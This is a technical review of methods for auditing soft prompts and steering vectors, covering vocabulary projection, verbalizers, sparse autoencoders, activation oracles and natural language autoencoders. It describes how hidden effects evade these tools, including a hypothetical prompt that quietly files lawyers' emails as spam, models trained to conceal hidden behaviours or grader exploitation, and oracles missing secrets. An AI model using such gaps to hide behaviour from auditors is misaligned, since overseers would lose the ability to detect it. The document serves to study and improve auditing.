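A single counterexample refutes the claim that a reading method always works. But Khashabi et al. and Hewitt deliberately trained until they produced failures, so an auditor can infer almost nothing from their results about the next vector from an honest developer. A method could fail on every vector built to defeat it and still work on most others.

Evidence from ordinary soft prompts also gives little support for nearest-token projection. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a prompt trained to make a model concise. The tokens nearest to the prompt's learned vectors included "London", a Bengali word meaning "of individuals" and a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate". Their cosine similarity to those vectors was about 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, so none was a good match.

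Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a larger sample in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. For six models, they trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to give the model the skills of a version that had received further training, mostly in mathematics and programming. In every model, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as their nearest word, although in five of the six the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34. Reading the vectors by their nearest words therefore mostly showed where training began.

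The sixth model, GPT-OSS, gives the clearest comparison. Zhang and colleagues used *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to measure the gap between its next-token predictions and those of the better-trained version. The starting vectors closed 2% of this gap and the trained ones closed 86.8%. Yet almost all of the vectors had the same nearest tokens before and after training, so an auditor using nearest-token projection would have read nearly the same text for both prompts.

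These results also cast some doubt on the more hopeful findings of Lester and colleagues. They often found the names of the answer categories among the nearest tokens. One of their methods began training from those names, which may explain part of this result, but not all of it, because the names also turned up when training began from random numbers.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested the linear representation hypothesis on steering vectors that nobody had designed as counterexamples. If a vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should find the matching feature when it breaks the vector down. Shukla tried 950 concepts, four ways of making the vectors and five layers of a small Gemma model. The matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder's features could be at fault rather than the vectors, so this is a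 failure rate for one way of reading vectors on one model. It doesn't show how often an ordinary vector's effect changes with its strength or when it is combined with another vector. Measuring that would require a sample of vectors, each trained for a single purpose, tested at many strengths and in many pairs.

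## Translating soft prompts into text

Newer methods use a language model to describe what a soft prompt's vectors do, rather than looking up the nearest tokens. This description is called a *verbalization*.

A verbalization can be fluent but wrong, so researchers check their methods with *known-answer tests*. They train a soft prompt on a known task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and then give the method only the prompt's vectors. The method passes if the text it produces describes that task. Someone auditing a soft prompt that someone else trained may have no known answer to compare with, and can then only judge the method by how often it passed these tests.

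### Using the model's own reading

The model that runs a soft prompt already responds to it, so it may also be able to describe it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, tested this with a method called InSPEcT, which requires no extra training. They run the model on the soft prompt and save the residual stream at each of its $n$ positions after some layer $\ell$. They then write a second prompt in ordinary text. It lists a few example tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", and ends with $n$ placeholder letters. While the model processes this second prompt, they overwrite the placeholders' vectors at a layer $\ell^*$ with the saved ones:

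$$x_i^{\ell^*} \leftarrow p_i^{\ell}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

The model then continues the text. If it treats the soft prompt as something like a task description, it should continue with a description in the style of the examples.

Ramati and colleagues used two Llama models and the five classification tasks for which Khashabi and colleagues had built their misleading prompts. For each task, they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training. They measured what share of the task's labels appeared in each soft prompt's description, and how much the description's wording overlapped with reference descriptions. The best descriptions named every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 on word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. One description for the two-label film review task was "Categorize the tone of a text as positive, negative, or neutral". It gets the full label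 score because it names both labels, although the task has no "neutral" label.

These results cover four tasks. Ramati and colleagues left out the fifth, classifying questions by the type of answer they need, because its soft prompts performed poorly and gave poor descriptions.

On the other four, descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt's accuracy rose. This would help auditors, since the prompts that work best would also be the easiest to read. But many of the inaccurate prompts were copies saved early in training, so the link may arise partly because barely trained prompts contain little to describe. Other methods don't show the same link. Kongsomjit and colleagues recovered all five labels from a soft prompt that was only 41% accurate. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a soft prompt made a small model add one-digit numbers correctly 96% of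 the time, but when asked what the prompt meant, the model often described it as a task about continuing a sequence.

A soft prompt can encode a label that its description omits. For film reviews with five labels, InSPEcT's descriptions often included only "good", "neutral" and "bad". Ramati and colleagues found that with soft prompts whose descriptions named just three labels, the model still answered "great" for 55% of the great reviews and "terrible" for 43% of the terrible ones.

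### Looking for learned biases

InSPEcT can also detect things that the task description leaves out. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one of the three answers, so a model can learn to guess the answer from those words without comparing the sentences.

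This time, the second prompt asked which features the task used for each label. Ramati and colleagues counted how often the outputs contained words from a published list of these giveaways. The count rose from the start of training, while counts of common words and random words fell slightly. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with the true labels. If one sentence follows from another in 65% of the examples containing "outside", and the model predicts that it does in 70% of them, its bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when the giveaway word had appeared in InSPEcT's output, and centred on zero when it hadn't.

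So the descriptions contained information about an unintended shortcut that the prompt had learned. But the researchers found it by counting words from a list in earlier work on SNLI. Without such a list, an auditor would have had to notice a slight excess of words like "outside" in a large amount of generated text and guess that it mattered.

### A trained translator

InSPEcT's results depend heavily on which two layers the researcher picks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 possible pairs, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most of them give nonsense. They therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take the 20 vectors of a soft prompt as input and write a description.

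This kind of training needs many soft prompts paired with correct descriptions. No such collection existed, so they made two:

- For the synthetic set, another language model invented 5,500 classification tasks. Each has five closely related labels, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula", and 100 sentences per label. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a soft prompt on each task and paired it with the list of labels.
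- For the general set, they took 539 training tasks and 96 test tasks from an existing collection that includes summarizing, translating and writing questions. They paired each soft prompt with the collection's written instructions for the task, and added ten paraphrases of the instructions for each training task.

They trained one translator on each set and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen.

| Test tasks | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
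|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Share of the true labels named (recall) | 0.80 | 0 |
| General | Word overlap with the official instructions | 0.238 | 0.143 |
| General | Similarity in meaning to the official instructions | 0.427 | 0.269 |
| General | Share of the soft prompt's performance kept when the text is used as a prompt | 32% | 13% |

InSPEcT's result of zero looks odd next to the earlier results, since in the same study it named every label for three of Ramati and colleagues' five tasks. The choice of layers probably explains the difference. For those five tasks, the researchers searched for the pair of layers whose output best matched the true answer. A full search for the synthetic set would have taken about 95 days, so they chose one pair using 50 training tasks and applied it to the whole set. The zero may be closer to what an auditor would get, because an auditor doesn't know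 the true answer and can't search for the output that best matches it. For a soft prompt that sorts sentences about musical instruments, InSPEcT wrote "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", which is almost word for word one of the example tasks that Ramati and colleagues wrote for the second prompt.

The translator's recall of 0.80 could also partly reflect guessing. For a task with the labels analgesic, antifungal, antibiotic, antiviral and antipyretic, it named the first four and added "antiseptic". A translator that had picked up only the topic, types of medicine, could have guessed several of these. The labels in every synthetic task are closely related, so we can't tell from recall whether the translator read the labels or guessed them. One could measure how well guessing works by giving a model only the topic and asking it for five likely labels.

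One translation from the general set is only partly correct. In the original task, the model sees two sentences joined by "because", decides whether the first could be a result of the second, and answers "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator's description begins "Determine if the explanation for the given plot hole or inconsistency is plausible" and then gives both answers correctly. It also captures the general idea of judging an explanation, but the task has nothing to do with plot holes. The invented part is as fluent as the rest, and an auditor who believed it would test the soft prompt on fiction.

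Other translations were entirely wrong. For a dataset of film reviews with five labels, the general translator described the task as sorting posts into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For the same dataset, the translator trained on the synthetic set listed all five true labels, followed by several extra ones such as "wonderful" and "awful".

### Two ways to score a translation

The scores for the general set come from two comparisons. Similarity to the official instructions is simple to compute, but a correct description can score badly if it uses different words, and an overlap of 0.238 is hard to interpret on its own.

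The alternative is to use the description as a prompt and see whether it works. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, named this *plug-in evaluation*. They developed it for new words with trained embeddings, because a model's explanation of such a word "may be unrelated or hallucinated". For a soft prompt $P$ and a verbalization $t$, with $s$ for the score on the task and $s_0$ for the score with neither, the share of the effect that the text reproduces is

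$$\frac{s(t) - s_0}{s(P) - s_0}$$

Patel and colleagues had already proposed a similar measure, the difference in performance between a soft prompt and its text translation. They used it to test *faithfulness*, and treated *scrutability*, whether a person can understand the text, as a separate requirement. A text can be faithful without being scrutable. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, and the model offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, but a person would not read "lack" as a request for brevity.

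The 32% that Kongsomjit and colleagues report is the translations' score on the general tasks, 0.22, divided by the soft prompts' score, about 0.70. Neither score subtracts what the model could do without a prompt or translation. They also generated ten translations per soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples. An auditor who has only the vectors can't make that selection. Without it, the translations scored 0.18, about 26% of the soft prompts' performance.

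A translation can still be correct even if it keeps only a small share of the soft prompt's performance. The official instructions scored only 0.236 on the training tasks, so even a correct description loses about two thirds of the performance, perhaps because the soft prompt also conveys the exact form of the expected output.

A translation can also get a high plug-in score for reasons unrelated to the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a control for this, in experiments on finding objects in images. The researchers trained soft prompts of one to three vectors. With a soft prompt active, the model described the objects in the training images and then condensed its descriptions into one instruction. This instruction scored 12.5 out of 100, compared with 10.8 for simply naming the objects. The same procedure without the soft prompt produced an instruction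 that scored 12.2, so most of the gain came from having the model describe the training images. The soft prompt improved the result on ten datasets and worsened it on the other ten.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in known-answer tests for methods that describe a model's activations. A Llama model that saw only the original text answered 64% of a standard set of factual questions correctly, the same as the better of two such methods. They then trained the target model on facts the describing model couldn't know, about invented people, and both methods scored zero. When only the describing model knew the facts, it still gave them as answers in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the question.

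Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator receives only vectors, so it can't rely on the text of the task in this way. It can still fill gaps with details typical of the descriptions it was trained on, which may have caused the plot holes.

### Why a second effect would go unnoticed

Suppose a company's soft prompt makes a model sort customer emails by topic and also file any email that mentions a lawyer as spam. One email in 200 mentions a lawyer. The prompt's official description includes only the sorting by topic.

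A verbalization that repeats the official description gets a perfect similarity score, while one that also includes the rule about lawyers scores lower because those words aren't in the official description.

Plug-in evaluation does little better. If the auditor scores answers against the correct topics, as Kongsomjit and colleagues did with their tasks, leaving out the rule raises the score, because the plain description sorts the lawyers' emails correctly and the soft prompt doesn't. If the auditor instead counts how often the text and the soft prompt lead to the same answer, leaving out the rule lowers the score by at most half a percentage point. Wording alone can change a score by more than that. In Kongsomjit and colleagues' check, paraphrases of the official instructions scored 0.269 and the originals 0.236, although they meant the same thing. The auditor also can't treat the unexplained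 part of the soft prompt's performance as a warning sign, because honest descriptions leave most of it unexplained too.

The translator's training creates a further problem. Kongsomjit and colleagues had no record of what each soft prompt had learned, so they used the task description as the target text. If a soft prompt in the training set had learned a shortcut like the ones in SNLI, its target text wouldn't mention the shortcut, and training would push the translator towards leaving it out. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns "what" a task is and not "how" the soft prompt solves it. They suggest building new tasks from known sub-tasks, so that the target text could list each one. This would help with sub-tasks that the researchers thought to include.

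A method that doesn't learn from task labels avoids this problem. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested their own such method, SALVE, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Training a second model on such numbers can pass on the preference, even though a reader can't see it in them. SALVE trains a soft prompt on the numbers, puts it in place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. It collects many candidate sentences and tries each as a real system prompt. It then keeps the four that best predict the numbers and has the model extend them sentence by sentence. The final text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

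Here plug-in scoring helped uncover an effect that no label mentioned. But love of the animal was the main difference between these numbers and ordinary ones, so no stronger effect competed with it. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt. In roughly a third of those runs, the search found but discarded a text that named the animal, which suggests that a more generic text predicted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues warn that the recovered prompts "may reflect only a dataset's most salient effects".

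SALVE also adds things that aren't there. From data selected to make a model sycophantic, it recovered a prompt that contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a claim to be "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues could dismiss the claim about carbs as invention because they knew what the data was for. An auditor who didn't know would have to test how the model responds to questions about carbs.

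## Reading steering vectors with interpretability tools

A steering vector acts on a model's activations, so an auditor can try to read it with interpretability tools. Researchers built those tools for activations, the vectors that a model produces while it processes text. A steering vector is usually the difference between two activations. It can be much shorter than a natural activation, or much longer after a developer multiplies it by a large strength $\alpha$. A tool may still return a confident reading of a vector it wasn't built for.

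### Projecting onto the vocabulary

The *logit lens* takes the last step of the model's computation, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer. If we leave out a normalization, the score of token $t$ for a steering vector $v$ is

$$s_t = u_t \cdot v$$

where $u_t$ is the output vector that the model has learned for that token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that $v$ promotes directly, and the lowest-scoring ones are those it suppresses. The logit lens needs no training, so a steering vector can't fall outside its training data. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, and it ignores everything the layers in between do with the vector.

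The logit lens may work better on differences between activations than on ordinary activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. When they applied the logit lens to a raw activation, it mostly picked up structure that all the model's answers share, so they subtracted the original model's average activation from that of the trained copy, much as developers do to make a steering vector. When they applied the logit lens to this difference, the secret word ranked far above chance while the model was giving hints, but sometimes close to chance while it was refusing to talk about the word or answering an unrelated question.

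The output is still only a list of tokens. It can show that a vector stands for "leaf", but it may not show that a vector makes a model defer to its users, because such a vector may not promote any particular word.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder uses a dictionary of learned features instead of the model's vocabulary. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

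$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ never returns a negative number. Training brings $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most entries in $f$ at zero. People then name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. All the training data are activations from text.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested the method directly. From 340 pairs of prompts, they computed a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They ran it through a published autoencoder for the same layer, then did the same with a vector of zeros. Adding zeros to a model changes nothing, so the correct decomposition of that vector is empty. The table shows every feature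 that was among the five strongest for either vector:

| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |

The two vectors share four of these features, at nearly the same strengths. The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the fixed term $b_{\text{enc}}$ outweighs it. An auditor who looked up feature 4888 would therefore have learned only about the autoencoder.

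Some components are present in the model's activations regardless of the text. For example, the activations are strongly negative on average in the direction of feature 4888, and the encoder offsets this with a bias of 86.20. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Multiplying the resulting vector by a larger number doesn't restore the missing component.

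The autoencoder also cannot represent a negative amount of a feature. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts showing the opposite of corrigibility, so the steering vector should reduce them. The decomposition instead gives them a strength of zero. One of them, feature 14004, points in nearly the opposite direction to feature 3517 (cosine similarity −0.82). The decomposition lists 3517 as present, even though it was rarely active on either set. An auditor would conclude that the vector adds 3517, but it is more natural to say that it removes 14004.

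These problems may partly explain Shukla's result, in which the matching feature turned up no more often than expected by chance. They also fit two earlier findings that Mayne and colleagues cite. In one, some features in a decomposition had no visible connection to the steered behaviour. In the other, vectors rebuilt from their features performed much worse than the originals at tasks such as translating English into Spanish.

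Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two activations in each pair separately and then subtracting the feature strengths. The autoencoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. However, the errors of the two decompositions may add up, and the auditor needs the original prompts, which don't exist for a vector trained by gradient descent. For such a vector, the auditor could decompose the model's activations with and without it and compare the results. If the vector is applied at high strength, though, the steered activations may be unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data.

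### Activation oracles

A list of features still leaves the auditor to work out what they mean together. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The auditor writes a question containing placeholder tokens, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after a row of question marks. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the vector $v_i$ that the auditor wants to read to the oracle's own residual stream $h_i$ at placeholder $i$:

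$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so a short difference vector reaches the oracle at the same size as any other input. This avoids one of the problems with sparse autoencoders, but it also means that the oracle gets the same input for $v$, $2v$ and $10v$. Hewitt's vector steers for a different task at each of four strengths, yet it would give an oracle the same input at all four. To find out what a particular strength does, an auditor would have to give the oracle the steered activation $h + \alpha v$ instead of the vector.

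The training set contained about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a system prompt the model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the activations. All the activations came from the unmodified model reading text, but Karvonen and colleagues designed the oracle to accept differences between activations too. They tested this once, by fine-tuning copies of two models to give bad advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the same harmless prompt. It identified the subject of the bad advice about as well as an earlier method that had to be tuned for each task. This test is the closest they came to having the oracle read a steering vector, but the oracle had to identify little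 more than a topic.

In their known-answer tests, the activations came from models with either a secret word or a hidden instruction to follow. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. It identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Each score used the better of two wordings of the question, which the researchers chose using separate prompts.

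An oracle that is wrong four times in five could still be useful if the auditor knew which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied this on four oracles, with 6,000 samples per method on each. The oracles named the secret word in 17% to 65% of cases. They were also asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones on any of the four. One oracle's average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For a model hiding the word "blue", it rated both a correct and an incorrect answer 100.

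Torrielli and colleagues got better results by asking the same question 20 times, taking the most frequent answer, and using its share of the 20 answers as the confidence. In the "blue" example, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. Results improved further when they gave the oracle all 20 possible words and compared the probability it assigned to each, which more than doubled accuracy in the best case. An auditor looking for an unknown second effect in a steering vector has no such list, so repeated sampling is the more realistic option.

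The oracle's accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. For one 27-billion-parameter model, it was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. A steering vector is specific to the layer where its developer adds it, and the oracle may not be accurate at that layer.

Agreement between samples doesn't help if the oracle makes the same mistake every time. Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on activations from a model with a secret word made it worse at reading that word, though they had expected it to become especially good at it. For models that were trained only on the game and gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word exactly in 94% of cases. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained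 on a model with the same secret. Simple classifiers could still detect the word in the internal state of the same-secret oracles, so the information had reached them but they failed to report it. For models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller.

The oracle may have learned to disregard the secret because it was present throughout training, while the training questions were about other things. If so, an oracle trained on a model with a steering vector permanently switched on could overlook that vector. Bersia and Gaintseva worked with fine-tuned models, so this remains a guess. It would be safer to train the oracle on the unsteered model.

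### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need such answers. It consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the reconstruction error:

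$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. With $\bar h$ for the average activation, the share of variance that the texts explain is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

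Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Since the reward doesn't require the texts to be true or readable, the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

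A text's reconstruction can score 0.8 even if the text omits the steering vector. If $v$ is a tenth as long as the activation and at right angles to it, it contributes only about 1% of the squared length of the sum, so leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction. Yet steering of about this size can change what the texts say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer towards or away from the belief that it was being tested, using a strength of 0.1 relative to the typical length of an activation. In all six evaluations where they tried both directions, the verbalizer's texts mentioned testing more often when they steered towards the belief and less often when they steered away from it. This happened even where the model itself never mentioned being tested. However, the experimenters knew which idea to look for and used a grader written to find it.

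Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a broader test with steering vectors for 58 concepts. They added each vector at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checked whether the verbalizer's text mentioned the concept. They had trained the verbalizer on activations from layer 24, but it detected the concepts more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that takes activations from 28 layers at once was more sensitive to the steering.

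In both studies, the verbalizer received the steered activation, not the vector by itself. It was trained on activations from text, scaled to a length of 1. Rescaling a steering vector to that length would not restore the components that Mayne and colleagues found are removed by subtraction. A description of the bare vector is therefore harder to trust than a description of the steered activation.

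Even for ordinary activations, the texts contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer's text falsely claimed that the passage mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby positions. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

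They could measure this because they had the original passage to compare with. That comparison works badly for steering because the passage probably doesn't contain the idea the vector adds, so an auditor who checked the text against it would dismiss that idea as made up. Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem when they rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The texts became more accurate, but the verbalizer became less sensitive to steering, perhaps because it had learned to stay close to what the passage supports. Auditors would learn more about steered activations by generating several texts with the vector on and several with it off, then looking for ideas that recur only when it is on.

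A better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee more useful texts. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising and detection of steering vectors kept improving for most of the training, but the texts became less informative about a book's historical period and about the methods the model was using to solve mathematics problems. The verbalizer has limited space, so it may replace information an auditor would want with information that helps the reconstructor more.

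The strongest evidence for these tools in an audit comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator different sets of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's behavior. Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could find it without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped the investigator connect an odd habit to the grading system, and didn't help it find many more of the individual biases. This autoencoder was also a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already held information about the biases. A version trained at a later layer never mentioned the grading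 system.

### Tools in the hands of an investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they combined two training methods for instilling it with two for stopping the model from confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in an investigation if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

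With nothing but the ability to chat with the model, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It didn't look inside the model at all: a second language model wrote many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, and the agent read the results. The tools that use the model's internals did less well:

- On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
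- On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.
- Activation oracles were among the better ones. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Some of these tools had produced accurate evidence when the researchers tested them separately. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between how well a tool works alone and how much it helps an agent the "tool-to-agent gap", and give three reasons for it. Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. Some tools misled them. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agents' success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For a model that cheated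 on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

Interpretability tools can look much better in individual cases than on average. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the bias in 15 runs by generating many opening phrases for the model's answers, which requires no access to the model's internals.

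AuditBench doesn't include natural language autoencoders, and its behaviours come from changes to the weights instead of steering vectors. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Still, a tool that identifies the right concept in a known-answer test may not help an audit. To find out whether it does, one has to give it to an investigator who doesn't know the answer and compare the result with what the same investigator finds by talking to the model.

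### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Sparse autoencoders, oracles and natural language autoencoders all add a trained component whose errors the auditor has to consider. The model's own neurons need no further training. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap treat it as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

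Researchers had long avoided neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that it helps to look at what a neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make it easier to compare a steering vector with neurons elsewhere in the model. The same month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as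 an Interpretable Basis*, also concluded that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

To audit a fine-tuned model, Shone and Dunlap compare each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. The method can't be used on a steering vector without changes, because the vector doesn't alter the model's weights. An auditor could instead record which neurons in later layers become more or less active when the vector is on. This would show how the model responds to the vector at a given strength, which a description of the vector alone can't do. But the record would depend on the auditor's choice of prompts, and could miss a neuron that matters only after a rare trigger.

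### Testing a description

A fluent description of a steering vector is a hypothesis about what the vector does. To test whether the description depends on the vector, an auditor can repeat the procedure with random vectors of the same length. If these produce similar descriptions, the original shows little about the vector. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test on a sparse autoencoder using a vector of zeros, and the output resembled that for steering vectors. A vector of zeros can't be used to test an activation oracle, because the oracle's formula divides by the vector's length.

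The description also has to predict something about the model's behaviour that the auditor can check without the tool. Suppose a verbalizer describes a company's "sycophancy" vector as representing agreement with authority. If that is right, subtracting the vector should change the model's answers more when a mistaken user claims to be a doctor than when a user makes the same mistake without claiming expertise. The auditor can test both cases with the vector subtracted, with a random vector of the same size subtracted instead, and with neither subtracted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a random vector as a control when they edited a description, turned the edit into a steering vector and checked whether the model's answers changed as the edit predicted.

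A successful prediction supports only the part of the description that the auditor tested. The description can still leave out other effects, even obvious ones. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the verbalizer to 50 random positions in each long answer, and this suspicion appeared less often in the verbalizer's texts than in the answers. The verbalizer didn't mention the suspicion even at positions right next to the sentence where the model stated it.

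## Training interventions to be readable

The methods described so far interpret a vector after it has been trained. A developer who expects an audit could instead train the vector so that the model can describe it. The usual approach is to put the vector in an ordinary sentence where a word would normally go.

### A new word in the vocabulary

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed teaching language models new words, or *neologisms*. They argue that models form concepts that don't quite match human ones, so people need new words to talk about them. In October 2025, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in detail on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They added one token to the vocabulary and trained only its embedding. The new word is therefore a single-vector soft prompt, but unlike an ordinary soft prompt, it always appears in a sentence.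 Each training example contains a question, a request such as "Give me a ~wrong answer", where "~wrong" is the new word, and two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, and gradient descent makes the first answer more probable relative to the second.

They trained seven words, each on 700 questions. To get a description of a word, they asked Gemma twelve questions about it and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the answers into one instruction. They also asked Gemma for synonyms. They then used plug-in evaluation, replacing the new word with the description or a synonym. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each replacement closed. A score above 100% means the answers were further from Gemma's normal behaviour than the examples were.

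| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
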